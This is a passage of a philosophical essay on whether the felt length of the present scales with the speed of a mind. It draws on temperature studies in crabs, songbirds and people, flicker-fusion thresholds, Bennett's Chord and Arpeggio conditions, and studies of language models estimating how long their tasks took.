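Warming doesn't automatically speed up a rhythm evenly, either. When Tang and colleagues simulated 1,270 neurons that fire in bursts, only about 60 per cent kept bursting and sped up steadily over the whole temperature range. Real crabs vary too. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (Powell, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) reports that a second stomach rhythm, about ten times slower, speeds up with temperature much as the first one does. But *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent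 differences in temperature robustness* (2023) reports that in another crab species, the proportions of the cycle change with warming and the rhythm slows down again at 28 °C.

The thirty neurons that control a crab's stomach probably don't experience anything, so they provide no evidence about the specious present. But they make it credible that a nervous system could change speed severalfold and keep the same pattern of activity.

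### The slowed song of the zebra finch

A male zebra finch sings a single learned phrase, or motif, which lasts between half a second and a second and varies in timing by only about 1 per cent. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) investigated which part of the brain sets the song's pace. They fitted ten birds with a 0.7-gram device that could cool HVC, a song-control area near the surface of the brain, on both sides.

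All ten birds sang more slowly when the device cooled HVC. Their motifs lengthened by between 16.9 and 44.9 per cent, which corresponds to k between about 1.17 and 1.45. The stretching was nearly even across time scales:

| Part of the song | Average stretch per degree of cooling |
|---|---|
| Sound structure within a syllable | 2.88% |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.70% |
| Start of one syllable to start of the next | 3.05% |
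| A whole motif | 2.83% |
| Start of one motif to start of the next | 3.19% |

The gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables, so one mechanism may start a syllable and another carry it through. The quality of the sound hardly changed, because the cooling did not affect the finch's vocal organ. The finch sang the same sounds for longer, as a person does when speaking slowly. For the uniformly slowed listener, by contrast, an A drops from 440 vibrations a second to 0.44.

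Long and Fee then cooled RA, the area that relays HVC's commands. After allowing for some cold spreading to HVC, they found no effect on the song's timing. Yet in anaesthetised birds, cooling RA by 10 degrees cut its neurons' spontaneous firing to 40 per cent of the normal rate. An area can therefore slow a great deal without slowing the behaviour it helps to produce.

Newer work supports the view that HVC sets the pace. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used flashes of light to excite neurons in HVC while birds sang. The birds usually stopped, and often restarted the motif from the beginning. When the researchers silenced HVC's input from the thalamus in the middle of a motif, the birds still finished it.

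If some circuit sets the length of the specious present as HVC sets the pace of the song, then a scaling window scales with the speed of that circuit. Which circuit it is matters when an experimenter cools only one brain area, though philosophers can ignore the question in cases where everything slows by the same factor. As far as anyone knows, cooling HVC doesn't slow the bird's hearing, and Trusel and colleagues note that HVC shuts out sensory feedback during singing. The bird presumably hears its slowed song at its ordinary speed of hearing, as both a fixed and a scaling window would predict.

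Slowing one part of a brain can also put its activity out of sync with the rest. Goldin, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, cooled HVC in seven canaries. Their songs stretched as HVC cooled to about 5 degrees below normal. With further cooling, syllables began to break into shorter ones in four of the birds. HVC never got that cold in the other three.

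Goldin and colleagues explain this with a model in which HVC sends pulses to breathing circuits that have their own rhythm. At 20 pulses a second, the breathing pressure rises once for every two pulses, or ten times a second. At 14 pulses a second, it rises once for every pulse, or 14 times a second, so slowing HVC makes the output faster. Uniform slowing would not do this, because the breathing circuits would slow as well and the ratio would stay the same.

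A more uniform case occurs naturally, but the effect is tiny. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male finch's whole brain warms when he meets a female, which largely explains why he sings faster to her than when alone. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the warming is at most 1 °C and speeds up the song by about 3 per cent.

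Surgeons have also cooled small areas of the brain in awake people, during operations to remove tumours or epileptic tissue. Patients recited the days of the week while a probe on the surface of the cortex cooled the tissue two millimetres down by 6 to 8 degrees. Cooling a region that includes Broca's area slowed the recitation, whereas cooling the primary motor cortex made the speech less clear. The experiments measured the patients' speech, although these patients, unlike a finch, could have said whether anything *seemed* slow.

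### Counting seconds with a fever

For about a century, researchers have collected people's judgements about time when their body temperature changes. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked people with raised temperatures to count off seconds, and they counted faster when they were hotter. He suggested that a chemical process in the brain acts as a clock.

A fast internal clock makes people produce intervals that are too short but overestimate the length of intervals they are given. Suppose a fever makes someone's clock run 10 per cent fast. If she tries to produce a minute, she will stop after about 55 seconds, because her clock has already counted 60. If bells mark the start and end of a real minute and she has to estimate its length, she will say 66 seconds.

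Wearden and Penton-Voak (1995), in *Feeling the heat*, reviewed experiments published between 1927 and 1993 and converted the results to a common scale. Subjective time almost always sped up when body temperature rose above normal, and it generally sped up more with greater heat. It slowed when temperature fell, though few studies had tested cooling. A later review, *Frequency matters* (2023), calls this arguably the simplest and most reliable finding of its kind, especially for intervals of seconds to a minute.

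The effect is better established than its explanation. Hancock (1993), in *Body Temperature Influences on Time Perception*, sets out what a strict chemical clock would require. When chemists plot the logarithm of a reaction's rate against the inverse of its absolute temperature, the slope of the line is characteristic of the reaction. If everyone judged time by the same single reaction, everyone's line should have the same slope. Wearden and Penton-Voak thought it more promising to explain the effect by changes in arousal. They also noted that most of the studies used intervals under 100 seconds, which people probably timed by counting. These studies may therefore show little more than that people count faster when they are hot.

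van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, used a better-controlled method. Participants learned an interval and then reproduced it with two presses of a button while sitting up to the neck in a tub. In water at 38 °C their intervals had become shorter by the end of the session. This didn't happen in cooler water, nor was it just a matter of getting into a hot bath, since the effect grew as their bodies warmed. Their heart rates rose too, so arousal remains a possible cause.

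A second task makes it doubtful that the participants' whole minds had sped up. They had to choose the faster of two flickering squares before a deadline equal to the interval they had learned. In the hot tub they answered sooner. According to the researchers' model, they did so because they settled for less evidence, and the speed at which they gathered it didn't change systematically. This isn't conclusive, since the flashes arrived at the same rate however fast a participant's brain was running. But the results fit a faster internal clock better than a general speeding-up of the mind.

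Even if heat sped up every process in the brain, the change would be small. With a Q10 of 2, a brain 1 degree warmer would run about 7 per cent faster, and a specious present of 0.75 seconds would shrink to 0.70 on the scaling assumption. An experimenter can detect a feverish person's timing error only because the outside world keeps its usual pace. If the laboratory clock sped up with her, it would show exactly a minute when she finished counting to sixty. Most intervals in these studies are also far longer than the specious present, so people could misjudge them in this way whether the specious present is fixed or scales.

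### Fast eyes and slow eyes

Differences between species are larger. An animal's flicker-fusion threshold is the rate of flashing at which it can no longer tell a flickering light from a steady one. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016) reports tests on small birds trained to tell the two apart. The best pied flycatcher could do so at up to 146 flashes a second, and eight birds averaged 138. Humans reach between about 50 and 100, depending on the size of the light. Mogensen gives a threshold of 15 flashes a second for the leatherback turtle in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*.

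If the flycatcher's visual system takes in ten times as many separate moments per second as the turtle's, each second might feel longer to it, somewhat as if it lived in slow motion. Suppose also that flicker fusion measured the speed of an animal's whole mind, that the specious present became proportionally shorter as the mind ran faster, and that a person with a threshold of 60 Hz had a specious present of 0.75 seconds. The flycatcher's would then last about 0.3 seconds and the turtle's 3 seconds.

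Jason Schukraft estimated a 70 per cent probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in ways that matter morally. Mogensen puts it at 10 to 30 per cent. He is no more sceptical than Schukraft that rates of experience differ, but he doubts that the difference matters morally. The research group Rethink Priorities has drawn on flicker fusion in deciding how much weight to give the welfare of different species.

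The first step is also doubtful, because flicker thresholds change with the light. Boström, Haller and colleagues (2016), in *The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited*, found that three birds could follow faster flicker when the light was about twice as bright. If the threshold measured felt pace, time would slow down for a budgerigar in brighter light, and a person's felt pace could double depending on the size of the lamp she was looking at. Lee observes that hearing resolves time more finely than sight without seeming slower, which raises the same difficulty within a single mind.

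Differences between eyes could also explain the pattern across species. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (2022) collected 200 thresholds for 156 species, the highest from a beetle and the lowest from a snail. Nocturnal animals had lower thresholds than those active by day or at twilight. An eye that works in the dark benefits from collecting light for longer, which blurs rapid changes no matter how fast the rest of the animal's brain runs.

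*Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy et al., 2013) provides the best reason to think that more than the eyes is involved. The study compared vertebrates from sharks to mammals, allowing for the light each species lives in and how closely the species are related. Small animals with fast metabolisms tended to have higher flicker-fusion thresholds. A fast metabolism might speed up much of the brain, but it might only supply the energy for a more demanding visual system. Healy and colleagues also used the threshold as a measure of resolution, not of how fast time feels.

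Uniform slowing lowers the threshold, as with the display in the free-fall test. But a low threshold doesn't show that slowing is uniform, because a slow retina alone could cause it.

### What would favour a window tied to processing

Perfectly uniform slowing of a person's brain would be the worst way to test whether her specious present changes length in clock time. Any measure based on her answers, such as Dainton's white-noise method, would scale with k whatever happened to her experience. Slowing only part of her brain would be more informative, because the effect on her answers isn't settled in advance.

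One possible test would be to cool part of a patient's auditory cortex by 7 degrees, using the surgeons' method, and measure the span over which she hears notes together. With Q10 values between 1.3 and 2, activity there would slow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. If that area sets the length of the window, the span should grow from 0.75 seconds to between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds. A result in that range would favour a window tied to processing if the span also grew in proportion to each patient's measured slowdown.

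A span that stayed the same would be harder to interpret. The experimenter might have cooled the wrong area, as Long and Fee did when they cooled RA instead of HVC. Or the brain might compensate for temperature. Tang and colleagues point out that circadian rhythms do this, staying roughly the same length as the body warms or cools. A specious present that was compensated in this way would stay the same length in a cooled brain but still stretch in a uniformly slowed program, because the compensating mechanism would slow down too.

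The test also needs a way to measure the span. In *Time Perception*, Hoerl (2026) thinks the field has no agreed framework for finding measures that bear on whether, and in what sense, people consciously experience time. The candidates he lists include ambiguous figures and metronome beats, the kind of evidence Dainton rejected when Pöppel used it.

None of the studies above measured a span of this kind. Work on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, comes closest to linking the speed of one brain area to an impression of time. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments* (2015), Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues trained rats to classify intervals as long or short. Activity in the striatum ran through its pattern faster when a rat judged an interval longer, and slower when it judged one shorter. Banerjee and colleagues add that changing the striatum's temperature can slow both this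 activity and the accompanying decisions. These findings are good evidence about how rats time an interval, but a rat could misjudge the gap between two tones without any change in how much it hears at once.

Even if cooling did lengthen the span that patients report, a defender of the fixed window could say that their reports are mistaken, like those of the slowed program. But the defender would again have to explain why reports made at ordinary speed are more trustworthy.

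## Computers that produce a moment step by step

Cooling a brain makes each of its signals slower, but lowering a computer's clock rate only lengthens the wait between steps, and each step takes as long as before. At k = 1000, the computer is idle nearly all the time. Many computers also perform operations one after another, while a brain's neurons work in parallel, and this difference remains at any speed.

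### The waits between steps

Suppose a program simulates the listener's brain by updating every neuron once for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. For simplicity, suppose also that the updates run without a break at ordinary speed, and that the operators slow the program by making it wait after each update. At k = 1000, it works for 0.1 milliseconds and then waits for 99.9 milliseconds. The three-note tune takes twelve and a half minutes, as before, but the hardware is active for only 0.75 seconds of that time, in 7,500 bursts.

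*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller on an extreme version of this case. Someone pauses a computation midway through an experience and leaves it for a thousand years. Shiller asks whether the experience stretches over the whole pause or the subject feels nothing during it. He also asks whether a machine whose clock ticked once in a thousand years would have experiences that came and went.

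Step-by-step computation matters most to extensionalists, because they think the experience of a tune takes up the same time as the tune. If the experience has to fill twelve and a half minutes, and the hardware does nothing for 99.9 per cent of that time, then the experience either continues while the hardware is idle or has gaps.

Experience could continue between updates if a stored pattern were enough to sustain it, but then a stopped program would go on hearing the same note indefinitely. It is easier to accept that the experience has gaps, especially if Galen Strawson is right that human consciousness keeps lapsing. *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* describes his view that people overlook the lapses because the content carries on from one burst of consciousness to the next. The slowed program's content carries on too, since each update starts from the result of the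 last. *The stream of consciousness* (Rashbrook-Cooper, 2016) gives an extensionalist account of the stream and criticises attempts to define it by the absence of gaps.

Introspection probably can't tell us whether there are holes. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Andrew Y. Lee (not the Geoffrey Lee who defends atomism) argues that introspection leaves open whether even a perfectly smooth experience, such as hearing a pitch rise, has a continuous or a discrete structure. His question concerns what the experience is like, not whether the process behind it pauses, but a listener who can't tell a continuous change from one made of very fine steps could hardly detect the waits between them.

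Matthew Soteriou's extensionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, offers a way to fill the holes without supposing that a stored pattern has experiences. Soteriou thinks that a subject's state at an instant depends on her state during an interval that includes it. On that view, the listener could be hearing the tune during a wait, much as two players who have adjourned a chess game overnight are still in the middle of it. But her experience during the wait then depends on what happens next. If the power fails before the next update, the interval has no later part, and it becomes doubtful that she was hearing anything. Phillips's explanation of postdiction also made experience depend on the future, but only a fraction of a second ahead at ordinary speed, whereas in Shiller's case the dependence could reach a thousand years ahead.

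The waits also create a new difficulty for a window that spans a fixed number of clock seconds. Operators can slow a program a thousandfold on average in several ways, depending on when they make it wait:

| When the program waits | Length of each wait | Most that a fixed window of 0.75 s can hold |
|---|---|---|
| After every 0.1 ms of processing | 99.9 ms | About 0.75 ms of processing |
| After every note | 249.75 s | One note |
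| After the whole tune | 749.25 s | The whole tune |

The tune and its waits take 750 seconds on every schedule, and the program goes through the same states and gives the same report. But if the window is a fixed length of clock time, the listener hears the tune as a whole only on the last schedule. The scheduling software would then determine how much music she could take in at once. Ordinary operating systems already run programs in bursts like these, switching between several that share a processor. If the window spans a set amount of processing, the waits don't count, and she hears the tune as a whole on every schedule.

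Retentionalists who believe in momentary experiences can mostly ignore the waits, because a single state presents all three notes, and a pause before or after that state doesn't change what it presents. The waits are harder to reconcile with Geoffrey Lee's atoms, which take time. An atom that takes 100 milliseconds at ordinary speed needs a thousand updates, so at k = 1000 it contains 999 waits. An extensionalist can say that an experience with a gap consists of two shorter ones, one on each side, but Lee can't, because an atom has no shorter experiences as parts. He would have to allow a single, indivisible experience to occur in scattered pieces of time, or to continue while the hardware is idle.

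Some philosophers would reject an earlier assumption, that the slowed program still performs the same computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports O'Ritchie and Klein's argument that correct timing is part of some computing tasks. A program that controls a car's brakes, for example, fails if it gives the right answer a minute late. This view conflicts with the usual idea that a computation is independent of whatever carries it out, though it could be a richer version of computational functionalism rather than a rejection of it. But uniform slowing slows the car as well, and a braking program at k = 1000 still works in a car that approaches the wall a thousand times more slowly. The example shows that timing *relative to the surroundings* can be part of a computation, and uniform slowing preserves that timing.

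### All at once, or one at a time

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks that timing matters in another way. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, treats a conscious moment as a combination of ingredients, each of them a physical fact about the system. If someone hears D just after C, one ingredient might be a lingering trace of C and another the brain's response to D. A moment also has a window, which is a short run of steps. Bennett asks how the ingredients have to be arranged within it, and he compares two answers:

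- **Chord**: the system has an experience only if, at some step in the window, all the ingredients are true together.
- **Arpeggio**: each ingredient must be true at some step in the window, but the system can have the experience even if they are never all true together.

The names Chord and Arpeggio come from music, where the notes of a chord sound together and those of an arpeggio sound in turn. Bennett called them StrongSync and WeakSync in the January version of the paper and uses the musical names in the version published in May. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that Arpeggio is a rival to Chord, even though any system that meets Chord's condition also meets Arpeggio's, because some experiences are possible under Arpeggio but not under Chord.

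The two conditions differ only in the order of "every" and "some". Every member of a committee may visit the office at some time this week, although there is no time at which every member is there. Bennett proves that the same can happen in a physical system, using one with three possible states, a, b and c. Let ingredient p be true in states a and c, and ingredient q in states b and c:

p = {a, c}, q = {b, c}.

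The ingredients are compatible, since both are true in c. Suppose the system goes from a to b, and these two steps make up the window. Of the two ingredients, only p is true at the first step and only q at the second. Each has occurred, but the system never entered c, the only state in which they are true together. It therefore satisfies Arpeggio's condition but fails Chord's.

If p is the trace of C and q is the response to D, this is a brain in which the trace fades just as D arrives. Bennett also proves that the gap closes if every ingredient, once true, stays true for the rest of the window, because all of them are then true together by the time the last one appears. Under this condition, a system that began in state a would have to go to c, not b. A lasting trace meets the condition for the listener, which is why Geoffrey Lee's argument from trace integration fits so well with Chord.

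The proof shows that the conditions differ but does not establish which one applies to consciousness. For that, Bennett relies mainly on neuroscience. In masking experiments, where one image can hide another from awareness, seen and missed images cause similar activity in each local brain area, but seen images also briefly synchronise distant areas. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain causes a strong local response that does not spread. Measures of how widely and intricately such a response spreads also track whether people are awake, asleep or under anaesthesia. Bennett concludes that consciousness is associated with parts of the brain acting together, though he calls the inference from this evidence to Chord defeasible.

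His other main reason is that even a river or an old rock could meet Arpeggio's condition, given a long enough window and a suitable choice of ingredients. But Stack Theory, his wider theory behind the argument, already rules out rivers and rocks, because it requires a conscious system to distinguish the changes it causes from those it only observes. So he doesn't need Chord to exclude them.

Extensionalists can reply that a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second takes 25 milliseconds per cycle, and two areas can be in rhythm only over some part of that time. The evidence therefore shows coordination across tens of milliseconds, not a single instant at which everything is true. It also concerns very brief moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kent and Wittmann's complaint that most neuroscientific theories of consciousness cover only processes shorter than 300 milliseconds,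 which could explain why things seem simultaneous but not how people experience change. An extensionalist could accept Chord for three notes that a listener hears at once and reject it for three notes that she hears as a tune. Applied to the tune, Chord is almost the principle of simultaneous awareness restated for physical states, and extensionalists reject that principle.

Extensionalists don't have to settle for Arpeggio either, which ignores order. A system meets its condition whether it goes from a to b or from b to a, but hearing C and then D is different from hearing D and then C. Extensionalists would want the ingredients in the right order and suitably connected. Bennett's mathematics allows for this, because he shows how to treat a whole window of states as one state of a larger system. An extensionalist could say that the relevant ingredients are facts about windows. Bennett would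 reply that Chord concerns the base level, where each fact holds at a single step. They disagree about whether everything that makes up an experience of change must fit into one such step, and neither the three-state proof nor the sleep studies can resolve that.

### Slow machines and serial machines

Slowing alone makes no difference to either condition in the January version, because Bennett's formal definition of time uses steps, not seconds. He numbers the states of a process 0, 1, 2 and so on, and requires each to differ from the one before. A program at k = 1000 goes through the same numbered states as at k = 1, so its ingredients are true at the same steps. Shiller's thousand-year pause takes no steps, because nothing changes during it. This is not evidence that the specious present scales with speed, though, since a window that spans a set number of steps scales with speed by definition.

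The result also depends on which changes count as steps. While a slowed computer waits for its next tick, its fans turn and its atoms jostle. If the numbered states described all of that motion, every wait would contain an enormous number of steps, and a window with a fixed number of steps would again cover only a small part of the computation. Bennett wants the states described at whatever resolution the ingredients have, so the result holds if the ingredients belong to the computation rather than to other physical activity, such as the turning of the fans.

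Bennett's later work measures the window in seconds, so slowing the system can matter. Suppose the window stays at 20 milliseconds and two ingredients occur 10 milliseconds apart. At k = 1000 they occur 10 seconds apart, so no window contains both, and Arpeggio's condition fails. But if all the ingredients are true together at some instant, slowing the system doesn't separate them.

Serial execution, by contrast, can break Chord at any speed. Suppose a moment needs three simulated neurons to be active together. A machine with three processors can do this, but a machine with one processor updates the neurons one after another. Bennett calls the number of contributors that can be active at once the machine's *concurrency capacity*, and he proves that a machine with capacity c never has n contributors active together if c is less than n. Here n is 3, and the single-processor machine's c is 1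 however fast it runs the program.

He suggests measuring the difference. The serial machine can activate each of the three neurons in three steps, but it can never have all three active together. The parallel machine can do both in one step. The two machines can give identical answers to every question, including questions about what they hear, but if Chord is true, at most one of them has the experience they both describe.

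The argument from gradual slowing against a fixed window therefore has a counterpart here. If operators moved the program from three processors to two and then to one, it would lose the moment without noticing. Bennett accepts this, and holds that matching behaviour can't settle whether a machine is conscious. His position is easier to defend than the fixed window, because moving to fewer processors changes which parts act together, whereas uniform slowing changes only how long everything takes.

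The serial machine can satisfy Chord more directly. After the third update, its memory holds the new values for all three neurons at once. If the ingredients are stored values, each stays true after it appears, so by Bennett's result about persistence they end up true together. Chord fails only if the ingredients are the *acts* of updating. Bennett has some reason to prefer acts, since he thinks the ingredients of a moment must interact, not just coexist. But he also acknowledges that no real machine is perfectly serial at the physical level, and that the practical question is which scale of simultaneous activity matters. Until someone answers that question, we can't tell from his theorem which actual computers Chord would exclude.

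### How large a slowed mind could be

In a second paper the requirement that ingredients affect one another leads to a limit on size. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, adds to Chord the condition that the parts of a system that contribute to a moment must exchange signals, there and back, within the window. Let θ be the length of the window in seconds and v the highest speed of the signals. If every part exchanges signals with a central hub, each round trip must fit into θ, so no part can be further than vθ/2 from the hub. Two parts on opposite sides are then at most vθ apart. In general, the diameter D of the system satisfies

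D ≤ κvθ,

where κ depends on which parts have to communicate. It is 1 for a hub and ½ if every part must exchange signals directly with every other.

With a hub, a window of 20 milliseconds and signals at 10 metres a second, the limit is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 metres. Bennett puts the diameter of a human brain at about 0.15 metres, so it fits. Uniform slowing divides the speed of the signals by k, and the limit then depends on what happens to the window:

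| Case | Signal speed | θ | Largest diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 10 m/s | 20 ms | 0.2 m |
| k = 1000, θ fixed | 0.01 m/s | 20 ms | 0.2 mm |
| k = 1000, θ scaled | 0.01 m/s | 20 s | 0.2 m |
| k = 0.000001, θ fixed | 10 million m/s | 20 ms | 200 km |
| k = 0.000001, θ scaled | 10 million m/s | 20 ns | 0.2 m |

If θ is fixed, the brain slowed a thousandfold breaks up into regions smaller than a grain of sand. On these figures, a brain 0.15 metres across exceeds the limit with only a small slowdown, once k is above about 1.3. Bennett says the numbers are only orders of magnitude, but a fixed θ allows very little slowing. This θ is much shorter than the specious present of 0.75 seconds and covers less than a tenth of one note, so a mind within the limit would still need traces or some longer form of unity to hear the tune.

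Bennett denies that θ is a free choice. He thinks that it comes from whatever mechanism binds the ingredients together, such as loops of activity between brain areas or the period of a rhythm, and each mechanism has its own timescale. Signalling sets a floor, because a system of diameter D can't complete its exchanges in less than D/(κv). The ingredients often set a ceiling too. If a moment depends on their staying true until the last one arrives, the window can't outlast the shortest-lived of them. Writing τ for that lifetime,

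D/(κv) ≤ θ ≤ τ.

For a human brain, the floor is 0.15/10 seconds, or 15 milliseconds, and Bennett's estimate of τ is about 50 milliseconds. In nature, the floor seems to vary with brain size. In published measurements from 15 primates, brain mass varied by a factor of 148, and the time a signal took to cross between the brain's two halves varied by a factor of about three.

Bennett does not apply the formula to a uniformly slowed brain, but doing so gives a clear result. Signals take k times as long, and the ingredients, loops and rhythms all last k times as long. At k = 1000, the permitted range is 15 to 50 seconds. A 20-millisecond window is far below that minimum, so on Bennett's account of where θ comes from, the window has to lengthen in proportion to k.

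The result is less clear for a computer with a lowered clock rate. Its signals still travel at close to the speed of light, so the limit on diameter hardly restricts it. But Bennett's condition covers the whole round trip, including any delay at either end, and he applies it this way to a brain linked to an external processor. If θ is between 20 and 50 milliseconds, a link with a 10-millisecond round trip could belong to one conscious moment, while a link slower than θ would leave two systems taking turns. In the slowed computer, a 10-millisecond round trip becomes 10 seconds, nearly all of it waiting. Whether that still fits within a moment depends on how long the moment's ingredients last. If they are stored values, they survive the waits, so the ceiling rises along with the floor. If they are events such as the switching of a transistor, which is as brief as before, the floor eventually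 passes the ceiling and no window is possible.

### Fragmented time in language models

Nobody has yet simulated a human listener, but some providers already offer a single language model in faster and slower modes (Garikaparthi 2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*). A model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By Garikaparthi's figures, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, a slowdown with k = 5. A fixed window of 0.75 seconds would cover about 37 tokens in the first case and seven or eight in the second, though the text could be identical in both. The user's message reaches the model as finished text, so there are no outside events whose pace could reveal the difference.

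Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks how such a system might experience time, if it made sense to credit it with experience at all. He considers only chatbots like those of early 2024, without images, tools or separate reasoning. Each token comes from a separate computation, and an operator can suspend the process after any token for any length of time without affecting what the model writes next. Similar gaps occur between messages in a conversation, and even the computation for a single token can stop and restart. Animals can't stop like this. If a child's brain paused while she was catching a ball, the ball would keep moving and she could miss it.

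Shanahan resists the inference that a language model could have only disconnected flashes of experience. William James compared a mind limited to such flashes to a glow-worm's spark, which lights up one point and leaves everything else dark. He contrasted it with ordinary experience, which looks a little way back and a little way ahead. When a language model produces a token, it draws on its context window, the text of the conversation so far, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in its design rules out something like Husserl's retention and protention.

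But a context window differs from retention. It holds a sentence from an hour ago in full, alongside the latest word, whereas a retained note is just past and already receding. The text in the window also needn't record anything the model experienced. Shanahan points out that people can edit a transcript, merge it with another, or have a different model continue it. A model that continues another model's transcript would therefore fail Husserl's condition that retention requires earlier experience. Retentionalists who drop that condition could count the model's current state as presenting the earlier words as past, provided it represents them as past and doesn't just use them.

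To save work, though, the software usually keeps intermediate results from processing earlier tokens, and these are closer to traces than the bare text is. If it discards them, it can compute them again from the text and continue as before. Whether the results had been kept or just recomputed would matter on Husserl's account, but not on a view in which only the present state counts.

An extensionalist can't locate the experience of a moment in any single state, so has to ask whether an experience could extend across tokens. If co-consciousness spans a fixed number of clock seconds, a user could divide the model's experience by waiting long enough before replying, but the wait would make no difference if co-consciousness spans a fixed amount of processing. Even then, something would have to join one token's computation to the next, and each computation affects the next only through the token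 it produces and the stored results.

Shanahan suggests that such an experience might also differ from ours in how much it varies from one moment to the next. What an animal perceives at one moment closely resembles what it perceived just before, because objects and paths in space are continuous, but a token need not resemble the previous one at all. He compares human experience to a line of nearly identical pearls, and a language model's to a necklace of beads in random colours. Since people notice change against a background of things that stay the same, he concludes that change as we know it wouldn't be part of the model's experience. This conclusion seems hasty, because the text before each new token stays almost entirely the same. If the model's experience took in the context and not just the latest token, it would have a very stable background.

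Shanahan doesn't offer any of this as a hypothesis that further study could confirm. He thinks we might one day speak of such systems as conscious and still have no use for the question of how time feels to them. On that view, the question of whether a faster mode feels different would also have no answer, whereas the theories in dispute here all assume that it has one.

### Guessing how long a task took

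Several researchers have asked language models about time directly. Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, and asked them beforehand how long each would take. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the real time, and GPT-4o's was almost four times. Their estimates rose somewhat with the real times (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35). The correlation for OLMo3-7B, a small open model, was −0.06, so its estimates did not track the real times.

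The models' estimates were not much better when they were asked after a task how long it had taken. GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. OLMo3-7B came close, estimating 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 27, but Garikaparthi attributes this to coincidence because its estimates were unrelated to the times of particular tasks. When GPT-4o used software tools on longer tasks, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. The models had no timestamps or other access to elapsed time, so their estimates had to come from learned information about tasks.

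Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that language models have some awareness of passing time. They showed six models pairs of replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly between 67 and 92 per cent of the time, and nearly always when they also saw the number of tokens. But the researchers had told them that a single model had written every reply at a constant speed, so they only had to pick the longer text. A person could similarly estimate the length of a speech from its transcript without having heard it. Wang and colleagues themselves say that a model can't tell how long a user spent typing, since it is inactive until the message arrives.

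Models can even describe felt duration in a convincingly human way without timing anything. For *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) wrote pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which event felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing chores or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. Most people choose the evening watching the fan, and the models gave the same answer. The 14 models shared every bias that 60 human participants showed, usually more strongly. Nothing in the test lasted longer for the model, which only had to predict what a person would say. A model's remark that a task "felt long" could also be such a prediction.

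These results are good evidence that the models tested had no inner clock they could use to report elapsed seconds. They are much weaker evidence about experience. A model run five times slower, with everything else unchanged, will give the same estimate because it performs the same computation. GPT-5's guess of 32 seconds would have been right on hardware about 1.7 times slower. A perfect simulation of a human would fail in the same way if her simulated world slowed down with her, and this alone would not show that she experienced nothing.

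A better test would ask about the *amount* of processing, which a mind could in principle track without knowing its own speed. Garikaparthi came close to this by asking models which of two tasks took longer. In 11 pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two of these right. The models did no better after completing both tasks than before. They seem to have judged by how hard the tasks looked. But 11 pairs is a small sample, and in the pair Garikaparthi describes, the times were 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, a difference a person might also miss.

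Even a clear failure on that test would show only that the model couldn't judge how long its processing had taken. Dainton could still say that the model's experience had a length it couldn't report. On Geoffrey Lee's retrospective view, it would matter whether "32 seconds" expresses an impression of how long the task had seemed or is just a plausible number. Giving the model a clock would make its answers accurate but wouldn't show whether they expressed such an impression.
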